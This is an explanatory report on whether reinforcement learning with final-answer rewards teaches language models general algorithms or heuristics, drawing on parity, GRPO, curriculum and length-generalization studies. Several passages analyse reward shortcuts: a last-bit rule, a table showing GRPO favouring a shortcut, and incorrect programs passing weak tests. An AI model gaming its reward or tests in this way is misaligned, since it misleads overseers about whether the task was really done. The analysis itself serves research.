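# Do Models Trained on Final-Answer Rewards Learn General Algorithms or Collections of Heuristics?

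## What is the difference between a general algorithm and a collection of heuristics?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a number. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is the base model. Many developers then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is correct. Researchers call this kind of training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". *The Past Is Not Past* (2026) describes it as the dominant paradigm, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language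 Models* (2026) calls RL the basis of modern reasoning models.

A general algorithm is a single procedure that gives the right answer on every instance of a problem, of any size, given enough steps. A collection of heuristics is a set of partial rules, each of which gives or favours the right answer on some inputs, with no guarantee on the rest. Both can earn full marks on the training problems, but their answers can differ out of distribution, meaning on inputs that depart from the training examples in some stated way, such as being longer or following changed rules.

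### One round of training

Each round of RL training starts with a problem whose answer the developer already knows. The model makes several attempts at it, which differ because the model picks each token with some randomness. An attempt usually contains intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and a final answer in a fixed format. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a program extracts the final answer, compares it with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the network's weights to make attempts with higher reward more likely (GRPO, a common method, scores each attempt relative to the others on the same problem). Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, call this a "guess-and-check procedure". The network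 still learns to predict tokens, but it now learns from its own attempts, weighted by reward.

The reward in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) checks only the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek also rewarded its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for following the required format, and ran the model's programs against test cases. In both designs, the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound.

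The base model matters because RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that pre-training supplies general language patterns, world knowledge and some reasoning ability. It can also supply format. With a suitable prompt, the base model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* already wrote well-formatted responses most of the time. When the base model lacks the needed behaviour, the reward has little to reinforce. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small networks to multiply seven-digit numbers from data in which one example in ten showed the written working. None of three runs learned the method during pre-training, and all three still failed after RL.

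A common measure of what a model can solve is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. A model that always solves four problems out of ten and never solves the other six has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 40%. If a second model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@1 is only 20%, but its pass@8 is about 83%, because the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.8 to the eighth power, or 17%. With eight attempts per problem, RL would therefore have a correct attempt to reinforce on most problems for the second model, despite its lower pass@1. Pass@k is misleading when lucky guesses are likely, as on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing has a pass@8 of 99.6%.

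### A running tally and a table

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example 01101, which has three ones and is therefore odd. It also describes the natural way to solve the problem at any length, which is to go through the bits from left to right and keep a tally of the parity so far. The tally flips at each 1 and stays the same at each 0. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example 0101, for which the tally is 0110, writing 0 for even and 1 for odd. The last digit of the tally is the answer, so the parity of 0101 is even.

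A table that lists every string of up to eight bits with its parity has 510 rows. On those strings, the table and the tally both score 100%, so nobody could tell from the answers which one was used. The table contains none of the 512 nine-bit strings, so someone relying on it would have to guess and would be right half the time, whereas the tally works on all of them with the same two rules. The table could in principle be extended, but it roughly doubles in size with every extra bit, and covering strings of up to 50 bits would take more than two quadrillion rows.

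The tally is a general algorithm. Each row of the table is the narrowest kind of heuristic, because it works for only one input. Most heuristics are broader and vaguer. For example, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a neuron that makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely when the result of a subtraction lies in that range. Vague rules like this don't help with parity. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so on random strings a rule that ignores even a single bit does no better than chance. Parity is therefore a clear example but a slightly unfair one, because partial rules can partly succeed on other tasks. For instance, checking a third of the bits is a decent guide to whether most of them are ones.

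A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the computation the task's designer intended. Suppose every training string with an odd number of 1s happened to end in 1, and every string with an even number happened to end in 0. A model that reported the last bit would earn full reward without counting anything. The same rule is also a poor heuristic for parity, since it is right on only half of all strings. Calling it a shortcut emphasizes the difference between what earns the reward and what the task requires.

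### Cases in between

Real networks often learn something between the table and the tally. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) examines a program that counts the ones in a string and then looks up whether that count is odd or even. The counting works at any length, but the lookup covers only the counts it contains. A version built from strings of up to 20 bits can therefore handle a 40-bit string with 12 ones but fails on a 25-bit string with 23. Transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language models) behaved in much the same way when Shaw and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 20 bits. They got some longer strings right but failed on strings with more ones than any in training. The training used labelled answers and no RL, so the result concerns what such networks tend to learn and leaves open what a reward would select.

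An algorithm can consist of very simple parts. Shaw and colleagues also wrote the running tally as a set of if-then rules that a transformer can execute, one position per layer. One rule, in effect, sets the tally at a position to 1 if the bit there is 0 and the position to its left has finished with a tally of 1. Seven such rules suffice for strings of every length, provided the network has enough layers, because the same rules apply at each position. A network made of small local rules can therefore still implement a general algorithm, if those rules together cover instances of every size. Training may not produce the shorter program, however. The trained networks resembled the count-and-look-up program, which needs 31 rules, perhaps because it takes fewer layers to run.

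A network can also combine heuristics with an algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow the order of three or five objects through a hundred rearrangements. Some networks merged neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then merged the pairs, and so on from layer to layer. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which eliminates half of the possible final orders, and then applied a merging scheme to what remained. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a network learned. Networks that only merged usually generalised better to longer sequences, but their accuracy still fell steeply once sequences were no longer close to the training length, so even they did not learn a general algorithm in the strict sense.

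### Inside the network and on the page

A model can carry out an algorithm within a single forward pass or across its chain of thought. A forward pass is one run of the network and yields one token. It has a fixed number of layers, so the number of steps it can carry out in sequence does not grow with the problem. In a chain of thought, each token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass, so the model can use as many passes as a long problem requires.

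With a written tally, each pass needs only the previous tally digit and the next bit of the string, so a table of four rows covers every case. A model can carry out a general algorithm on the page while each forward pass does little more than look something up. The algorithm can still fail, because the network must also locate the next bit. Shaw and colleagues compared two versions of the tally program, one that finds its neighbour by absolute position and one that uses relative position. When the programs were cut down to what the training strings required, the absolute version failed on longer strings because it had no information about the new positions, while the relative version still worked.

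In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) show how much written reasoning helps with parity. They gave parity problems to five language models with reasoning switched off, so the models had to answer directly. None solved the task at 128 bits, where solving meant 90% accuracy after a correction for guessing. With reasoning on, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved most of the tasks in the study at that size, and parity is not among the exceptions they list. They also trained small transformers from scratch to give the parity in one pass. At eight bits, with 65,536 training examples drawn from only 256 possible strings, accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1%, so these networks had not even memorized the answers. A shallow transformer can compute parity in theory, so the obstacle appears to be learning, and the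 better results of Shaw and colleagues suggest that success depends a good deal on the training set-up.

Tsilivis and colleagues found that RL led a model to write out its intermediate steps instead of answering immediately. They pre-trained transformers on strings of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples included the running tally, and the rest gave only the answer. After pre-training, a model that always chose its most likely next token answered immediately and scored about 50%, no better than chance. They then applied RL that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the typical response grew from one token to 50 as the model began writing out the tally.

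Simple arithmetic explains the switch if we assume rejection fine-tuning, a basic form of RL that trains the model to imitate its own attempts that reached the right answer. Out of 100 attempts, about 25 contain a tally and are correct. The other 75 are bare guesses, half of which are correct by luck. Tallies therefore make up 25 of roughly 62 correct attempts, or 40%. The next round raises their share to 57%, and the round after that to 73%. The tally becomes the model's default response once its share exceeds a third.

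The experiment provides only limited evidence about general algorithms, for two reasons. The pre-training data already contained the tally, and RL could fail if it began too early in pre-training. Also, every string had 50 bits, so the experiment did not test whether the model could handle a 51-bit string.

### Three kinds of evidence and their blind spots

Performance out of distribution is the most direct evidence of whether a model has learned a general algorithm. If a model trained on short strings also solves long ones, it can't be relying on a table of short strings. But every test stops at some size, and Altabaa and colleagues point out that a large enough model could memorize a table for any finite size. It also matters which property of the input the test increases. The networks of Shaw and colleagues might seem general if tested only on long strings with few ones, and Anil and colleagues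 had already concluded that the number of ones is a more relevant measure of length for transformers than the number of bits.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may have a working procedure but too few tokens to finish it. When GPT-5 added long binary numbers with reasoning on, 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the format, hit the token limit and were counted as wrong. Excluding them would have raised accuracy at some intermediate sizes by as much as 58 percentage points, though it would not have changed the overall grade on any task.

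Reading the written steps gives a view of the procedure, and a written tally is easy to check. However, an outcome reward puts no direct pressure on those steps to be right. A model that writes 0000 as its tally for 0101 has missed both flips, but the two errors cancel, so the last digit is correct and the reward is 1. Tsilivis and colleagues also tried a reward that checks the entire sequence, which would have given this attempt 0. Even correct steps may not show how the model reached its answer. It could compute the answer within a forward pass and then write plausible working that had no part in producing it, and a reader could not tell from the text alone.

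The remaining option is to examine the network's internals. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information, such as the current tally, from the network's activity. Li and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers switch off part of the network (ablation) or overwrite its activity with activity from a different input, and see whether the answer changes. Even then, Li and colleagues treat a match between a network's internal patterns and those of a candidate algorithm as necessary evidence, not proof.

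The phrase "bag of heuristics" entered the debate through work like *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong by jylin04, JackS and colleagues. They studied the internals of a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the board. Their "best guess" was that the network had nothing more unified, though they could not rule out that it also contained a succinct algorithm.

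A commenter on the OthelloGPT post pointed out that an algorithm inside a network can look like a set of unrelated rules, a problem for any study of a model's internals. An ordinary program for finding legal moves consists of a few nested loops, but a processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If a network performs all those checks at once, the loops are no longer visible. The commenter proposed looking for a short description that generates the whole set of rules. If one exists, the network may be running a crisp algorithm in parallel, which researchers could easily miss by inspecting neurons one at a time.

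## When does rewarding the final answer select a general algorithm?

An outcome reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so it can favour a general algorithm only if that algorithm earns more reward than the other approaches the model tries. The training update rule determines how much more it must earn, and compared with what.

### What GRPO reinforces

Suppose a model makes G attempts at one problem and n of them succeed. A success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G − n))/G. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each success then scores √((G − n)/n) and each failure scores −√(n/(G − n)). Training makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely.

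Now take any feature that an attempt may have, such as a particular step or method, and let it appear in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, add up the scores of all the attempts that contain the feature. The total is

√(n(G − n)) × (k+/n − k−/(G − n)).

The square root is positive as long as the group contains both successes and failures, so the bracket decides the direction. GRPO strengthens a feature if it is more common among successes than among failures, and weakens it if the reverse holds. (The derivation leaves out some details of real GRPO, such as the cap on the size of each update and the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.)

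With eight attempts and four successes, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Here is how four features might fare:

| Feature | Successes with it (of 4) | Failures with it (of 4) | k+/n − k−/(G − n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless step | 2 | 3 | −1/4 |
| Restating the question | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound method | 1 | 0 | +1/4 |
| Shortcut that gives the right answer | 3 | 0 | +3/4 |

GRPO weakens the careless step even though half of the successful attempts contain it. Rejection fine-tuning doesn't correct for the step, because it discards the failed attempts and imitates the successful ones in full, including any careless steps. In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues on rewriting strings of symbols, rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid steps than GRPO. With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as ordinary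 RL, so its weakness comes from repeatedly imitating small batches.

The same rule applies to the parity experiment of Tsilivis and colleagues, in which a model either wrote out a running tally or guessed. Suppose two of eight attempts use the tally and are right, and three of the six guesses are right by luck. Guesses make up three of the five successes but all three failures, so their total is 3/5 − 3/3 = −0.4, while the tally gets 2/5 = +0.4.

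However, the formula doesn't distinguish the sound method from the shortcut in the table. Both appear only in successful attempts, and the shortcut gets three times the reinforcement because more attempts use it. If the shortcut then spreads until every attempt succeeds, the standard deviation is zero and the group gives no training signal. The model would keep the shortcut, since nothing in training would favour the sound method. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model, but the proof covers only the success rate, not the method that produces it.

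### When right steps lead to right answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a more hopeful result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They show that GRPO with large groups makes correct reasoning more common if attempts with correct reasoning are more likely to reach the right answer than attempts with incorrect or incomplete reasoning. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's average reward. That average lies between the success rates of the two kinds of attempt, so those with correct reasoning get a positive score on average and the others get a negative one.

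The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that α, the success rate of sound reasoning, exceeds β, the success rate of bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues justify it by the strong logical habits that models acquire in pre-training, which is plausible for many mathematics problems. But β is an average over every kind of bad reasoning, and one shortcut can do much better than the average. Suppose 40% of attempts reason soundly but contain slips, and succeed 80% of the time. Another 50% reason badly and succeed 20% of the time, and the remaining 10% use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time. Then α is 80%, β is about 33%, and the theorem applies. The overall success rate is 51.5%, so GRPO strengthens both the sound reasoning and the shortcut, which is further above the average. Once the other bad reasoning has mostly gone, the average lies between 80% and 95%, and GRPO begins to weaken the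 sound reasoning. By then β exceeds α, so the assumption no longer holds. Wen and colleagues expect the opposite trend, with α rising and β falling during training, and sound reasoning could prevail if training removed the slips fast enough.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) models a network that already has a set of basic operations and must learn which one to apply at each step. The paper defines an operation's task-advantage ratio as the chance of final success when the network chooses it, divided by the chance of success when it doesn't. Training strengthens the operation if the ratio is above 1 and weakens it if the ratio is below 1. If the correct operation has a clear advantage at every step, RL finds the whole procedure, and the number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

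Parity is hard to learn without that advantage. The model goes through a string and decides whether each bit counts towards the answer, which depends only on a fixed, unknown subset of the bits. One wrong decision leaves the final answer with a 50% chance of being right, so a right decision helps only if all the others are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), where d is the number of bits. At 20 bits, that is about two in a million. The model of Tsilivis and colleagues avoided this problem because its pre-training data already contained complete tallies, so RL only had to choose between whole methods.

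Training can also converge to the wrong rule if the base model is weak. In an example from Barzilai and colleagues, the input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", but it accepts "2, 2" only if the input was 1. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. An attempt that begins with 1 succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. An attempt that begins with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must also be 2 and the input must be 1. Beginning with 1 is therefore better only if p is greater than 1/3. Always writing "1, 1" and always writing "2, 2" are equally simple rules, but training converges to the first, which is always right, if p starts above 1/3, and to the second, which is right half the time, if p starts below 1/3.

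### Following a chain of arrows

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theorems on how an outcome reward can produce a general procedure. Its task uses two separate chains of n points, or vertices, joined by arrows, such as 8→3→5→1 and 2→7→4→6 for n = 4. The model receives the arrows in jumbled order, followed by a starting vertex, and has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains the start. If the start is 3, the answer is 1. The model can write any number of vertices, and the attempt ends when it writes the last vertex of either chain. It earns 1 if that is the right chain and 0 otherwise, so guessing between the two ends earns 0.5 on average.

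If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one forward pass for every chain length. The task can encode tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, a problem that the conjecture implies such a transformer cannot solve at every length. Adding a fixed number of written steps does not help, so the number of steps has to grow with the chain.

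With enough written steps, a single layer suffices. At each step, the network attends to the arrow leaving the current vertex and writes the vertex at the other end. But the reward does not single out this solution. Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct a network that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never changes chains. It earns nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. On a chain of five vertices, a model that starts at the second, steps back nine times out of ten and turns round at the beginning of the chain would need about 1,800 steps on average, compared with three by the direct route.

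Training nevertheless finds the direct route when it includes enough easy problems. In Theorem 2, the network starts with a slight preference for forward over backward steps and some chance of jumping to the other chain. A fixed share c of the training problems are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed distance of the end. After a training time that grows at most in proportion to n²/(cε²), every step the network takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds from any starting vertex, including ones much farther from the end than the easy problems. Doubling the length of the chains multiplies the bound on training time by four, and halving the share of easy problems doubles it.

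The companion result (Theorem 3) covers training sets with no easy problems, in which every start is at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The network's behaviour then barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n, so in practice it learns nothing.

Both results follow from how a jump affects the reward. Once an attempt has jumped to a distant vertex, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its reward contains no information about the steps before the jump. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a jump. An attempt that needs three steps avoids jumping about half the time, so moving forward makes a noticeable difference to the reward. With 50 steps, only about one attempt in 70,000 avoids jumping, and the reward is almost pure noise. The network therefore learns to step forward from the easy problems, and because its starting weights treat all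 vertices alike, whatever it learns near the end of a chain applies everywhere else.

This also explains why the network drops the wasteful walk, even though the reward does not depend on the number of steps. Wandering gives the network more chances to jump, and jumps lead to failures. If the network never jumped, every walk would end on the correct chain and the direct route would have no advantage. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore have to assume that the network has some initial chance of jumping.

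### Why a range of difficulty helps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion for a different task and a more standard form of attention. Their network tracks a state through L changes. It can already carry out a single change but must learn through RL which change to look up next. The training signal from problems of length L is proportional to Δ^L × (1 − Δ), where Δ is the probability of the right next step minus the probability of an arbitrary wrong one.

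This expression is small both when the model does very poorly on a problem and when it has mastered it. At a margin of 0.5, problems with five steps give a signal of about 0.016, while problems with 50 steps give less than a trillionth of that. If practice on the short problems raises the margin to 0.99, the long problems give nearly two-thirds as much signal as the short ones. (In the full theory, the margin is smaller on longer problems.) Training on a smooth range of lengths can therefore let progress at each length help the model learn the next. If the gaps are too wide, the model masters the short problems, their signal fades, and the longer ones stay near zero reward for a long time.

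Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, to multiply. Its accuracy passed 90% within 100 updates when it was trained only on four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it was trained only on five-digit numbers. Training on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits produced steady progress from easier to harder problems. When the mixture included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on nine-digit numbers stayed at zero. These results show that training on easier problems can make harder ones learnable. They are weaker evidence that the model learned multiplication in general, since models trained on a single length did poorly on much longer numbers.

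Ran-Milo and colleagues tested their prediction on a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In each problem, the model had to find the value of one variable from a shuffled list of equations over 15 variables, such as x13 = x9 + x10 + 1. All arithmetic was modulo 2, so every value was 0 or 1. The complexity of a problem depended on the longest chain of equations leading to the variable the model had to find. The reward was based on whether the answer was correct and properly formatted, and the prompt contained no advice on how to reason. All tests used problems of complexity 15.

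| Complexity of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on the problems used in the test failed, but training on easier ones worked, even when the hardest level in training was 10. The mixtures also contained more variety, so Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with three difficulty levels each on the Qwen model. Variety alone does not explain the gain, because training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8% accuracy, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%, which is barely better than guessing a one-bit answer.

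However, Ran-Milo and colleagues note that training only on very simple examples also failed to generalize to the hardest ones. This is a little surprising because, in their small-scale version of the chain task, networks trained on starting points at most four steps from the end solved every test problem of up to 11 steps. The larger model evidently needs some problems that require a longer procedure, but nobody has worked out the minimum proportion.

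"Easy" is also relative to the base model. In another of their experiments, a small model had practised arithmetic problems with up to ten operations in pre-training. The RL mixture ranged from 10 to 20 operations, so its easiest problems were of a length the model had already practised. After training on this mixture, the model produced a correct answer within 128 attempts on 85% of the problems with 20 operations, compared with 43% after training on 20-operation problems alone.

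To see which method the Qwen model had learned, Ran-Milo and colleagues used a version of the equation task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. They had GPT-5.1 judge the written working in 100 correct solutions. In 98, the working traced the chain back from the target to a known value and then computed forward. This is good evidence that the successes were not lucky guesses, but the sample excludes failures. Without the same figure from before RL, we also can't tell whether training created the preference for this method or only made the model carry it out more reliably. Finally, GPT-5.1 judged only the written working, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

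### How far the theorems reach

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove their theorems for a network much simpler than a language model. It has one layer and linear attention, and training adjusts only some of its weights, from a symmetrical starting point. Most of these simplifications don't seem to affect the result. In small experiments, training all the weights from random values still produced direct traversal on nearly every problem, although the chains had at most 12 vertices.

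The initial preference for forward steps matters more, because it means the base model already has a weak form of the right step, which RL then makes reliable. The theorem also fixes the chain length n before training begins. The network learns to start anywhere on a chain of that length, but the result does not extend to longer chains, because the network has no weights for the extra vertices. Small errors at each step also add up. To complete 100 steps without a mistake 99% of the time, the network needs an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step, and the bound on training time grows with the inverse square of that rate.

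The biggest limitation is the choice of task. In the chain problem, the alternatives to the direct route are guessing, which earns half the reward, and wandering, which is slow but reaches the right answer on every instance given enough steps, so it is also a general algorithm. The theorem shows that RL can select an efficient general algorithm over an inefficient one or over guessing. It doesn't show what happens when a simple heuristic could score 95%. The equation task doesn't show this either, because a single mistake in arithmetic modulo 2 flips the result, and a nearly correct rule gains very little.

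Huang and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that applying the changes in the wrong order, or repeating some and skipping others, almost never produces the right final state. Under this assumption, a reward is strong evidence that the model followed the intended steps. Many real tasks violate it. A multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so a model can guess the right one, and an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests.

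Supervising the intermediate steps as well removes the first obstacle. In the set-up of Huang and colleagues, a network that receives the correct state at every step learns to solve problems that are too long to learn from an outcome reward alone. But it may still not learn a procedure that works at every length. A year earlier, much of the same team studied supervised training on short state-tracking problems in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025). They proved that the structure of the task determines how far beyond the training lengths the learned solution works.

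In the favourable case, exactly one change leads from any state to any other, so a network that looks up the wrong change gets the wrong next state. During training, it learns to attend sharply to the right change. After training on problems of a fixed short length, it can solve problems whose length grows as a power of d, where d is the greatest length the set-up allows.

In the unfavourable case, many changes have the same effect on the state. For example, when a network tracks one object while five objects change places, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move an object from the second position to the fifth, so a network that looks up the wrong rearrangement still gets the right next state fairly often. Its attention stays more diffuse, and it can solve problems only up to a constant factor longer than those in training. Training it repeatedly on its own solutions, with the length doubling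 each round, extends this range until it reaches d. In theory, then, even supervising every step produces a method with a known length limit, which a truly general algorithm would not have.

The model might also write no steps at all. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) examine how transformers track a state within a single forward pass. They call a solution a "shortcut" if it uses far fewer layers than there are steps to track. The word has a different sense elsewhere in this report, since a shortcut of their kind can be exactly right. One example is the pairwise merging that Li and colleagues found, which covers 100 steps in about seven rounds. For parity, counting the ones and looking up the total takes only one layer.

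Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 such tasks, using 100-step sequences labeled with the correct state at every position. On each task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers. But on parity, accuracy dropped when the researchers changed the proportion of ones, and dropped sharply on longer strings. The errors were concentrated on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training, which suggests the same count-and-look-up method that Shaw and colleagues' networks seemed to use. When Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers to write out each state, with a built-in bias towards recent tokens, accuracy stayed perfect in both tests.

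These experiments used no RL, but they bear on what an outcome reward can select. On strings of the training length, counting in one pass and keeping a written tally both get nearly every answer right, so they earn nearly the same reward. The impossibility result of Ran-Milo and colleagues does not rule out such accurate one-pass counting, because it applies only to chains that are long relative to the network's depth, and modern language models have dozens of layers. Under the GRPO rule, the written tally would gain on one-pass counting only through training problems on which one-pass counting fails.

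## Do reward-trained models solve problems longer than those they trained on?

A general algorithm works on problems of any length, so one way to test whether a model has learned one is to train it on short problems and then give it longer ones. Researchers call success on this test length generalization. Even a model that has learned a general algorithm will fail most long problems if it makes mistakes on individual steps often enough, so failing the test doesn't rule one out.

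### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its probability of completing t steps is then p^t, so it completes 20 steps 36% of the time at 95% accuracy per step and 82% of the time at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the longest task such a model can complete with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

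Accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the model has the algorithm, and it can rise on long problems without the model learning a new one. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99%, for example, more than doubles the success rate on 20-step problems.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this effect the "multiplicative barrier". A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps about once in 400 attempts, so it would probably fail all of 128 attempts and appear unable to solve the problem. At 70% per step, it would succeed about 17% of the time.

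To test the idea, they wrote problems in four unfamiliar algebraic systems, such as the rotor positions of a simplified Enigma machine. They used RL to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems that needed a single operation, so the reward could not have taught the models to chain operations. The test problems needed two to five operations. Of those that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6% in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on the problems they solved.

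Wang and colleagues also tested each step separately, giving the model the correct result of the previous step. The product of the step accuracies correlated with accuracy on the whole problem at between 0.69 and 0.96. That fits the compounding account, although a correlation doesn't show that the two are equal. Alongside the gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

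### When long chains do worse than predicted

The compounding formula greatly overestimates accuracy on chains of word problems. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings set the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. Before further training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%.

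Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills that single problems don't, such as keeping track of earlier results. Awkward numbers may also make chains harder, since a question written for one value is given the previous answer instead.

They then trained the model in five stages, starting with single problems and ending with chains of five. The reward depended only on the last answer in the chain. For comparison, another copy of the model received the same amount of training on single problems.

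| Problems in chain | Before RL | RL on single problems | RL on chains of 1 to 5, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

The two trained models are about equally good at single problems, but the one trained in stages solves far more chains of two, so the staged training must have improved something specific to chains. But it didn't produce a reliable procedure. With 86% accuracy per problem and independent errors, the model would solve 47% of chains of five and 30% of chains of eight.

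Very different starting points may explain why the weak results from training on single problems seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' models earned almost no reward at first, so they had a lot to gain on each step. By contrast, raising accuracy from 82.8% to 86.8% should improve results on chains of two by only about a tenth, even if errors are independent.

The order of training also mattered. Mixing all five lengths from the start cut accuracy on length-two chains to 12.7%, well below the model's starting accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Ran-Milo and colleagues, in which mixing easy and hard problems worked well, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

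Staged training also helped on harder tasks. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary RL on GSM8K. On propositional logic puzzles, it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary RL lowered it to 12.4%. Performance on geometry fell slightly. These gains suggest that the model learned something useful beyond the format of the chains, but they don't test whether it learned a procedure that works at any length, because competition problems have no fixed number of steps.

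### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues found one reason accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall anything, so any failure was a failure of execution. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to cause that drop.

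But the error rate rose as the task went on, even though the researchers scored each addition separately so that one wrong total did not count against later turns. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more new ones the models made. A likely explanation is that pre-training teaches a network to continue a text consistently with what came before, and a text full of errors probably continues with more errors.

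Qwen3 models trained with RL to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers. But the set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped too, since hiding earlier history from ordinary models reduced the problem.

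The researchers also measured how many additions models could complete in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed more than 100. Among other models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. This is strong evidence of reliable execution, but it isn't a clean test of length generalization, because the developers have not published the lengths of their training problems. A model can also add numbers in groups, so 2,176 additions need not form one long sequence.

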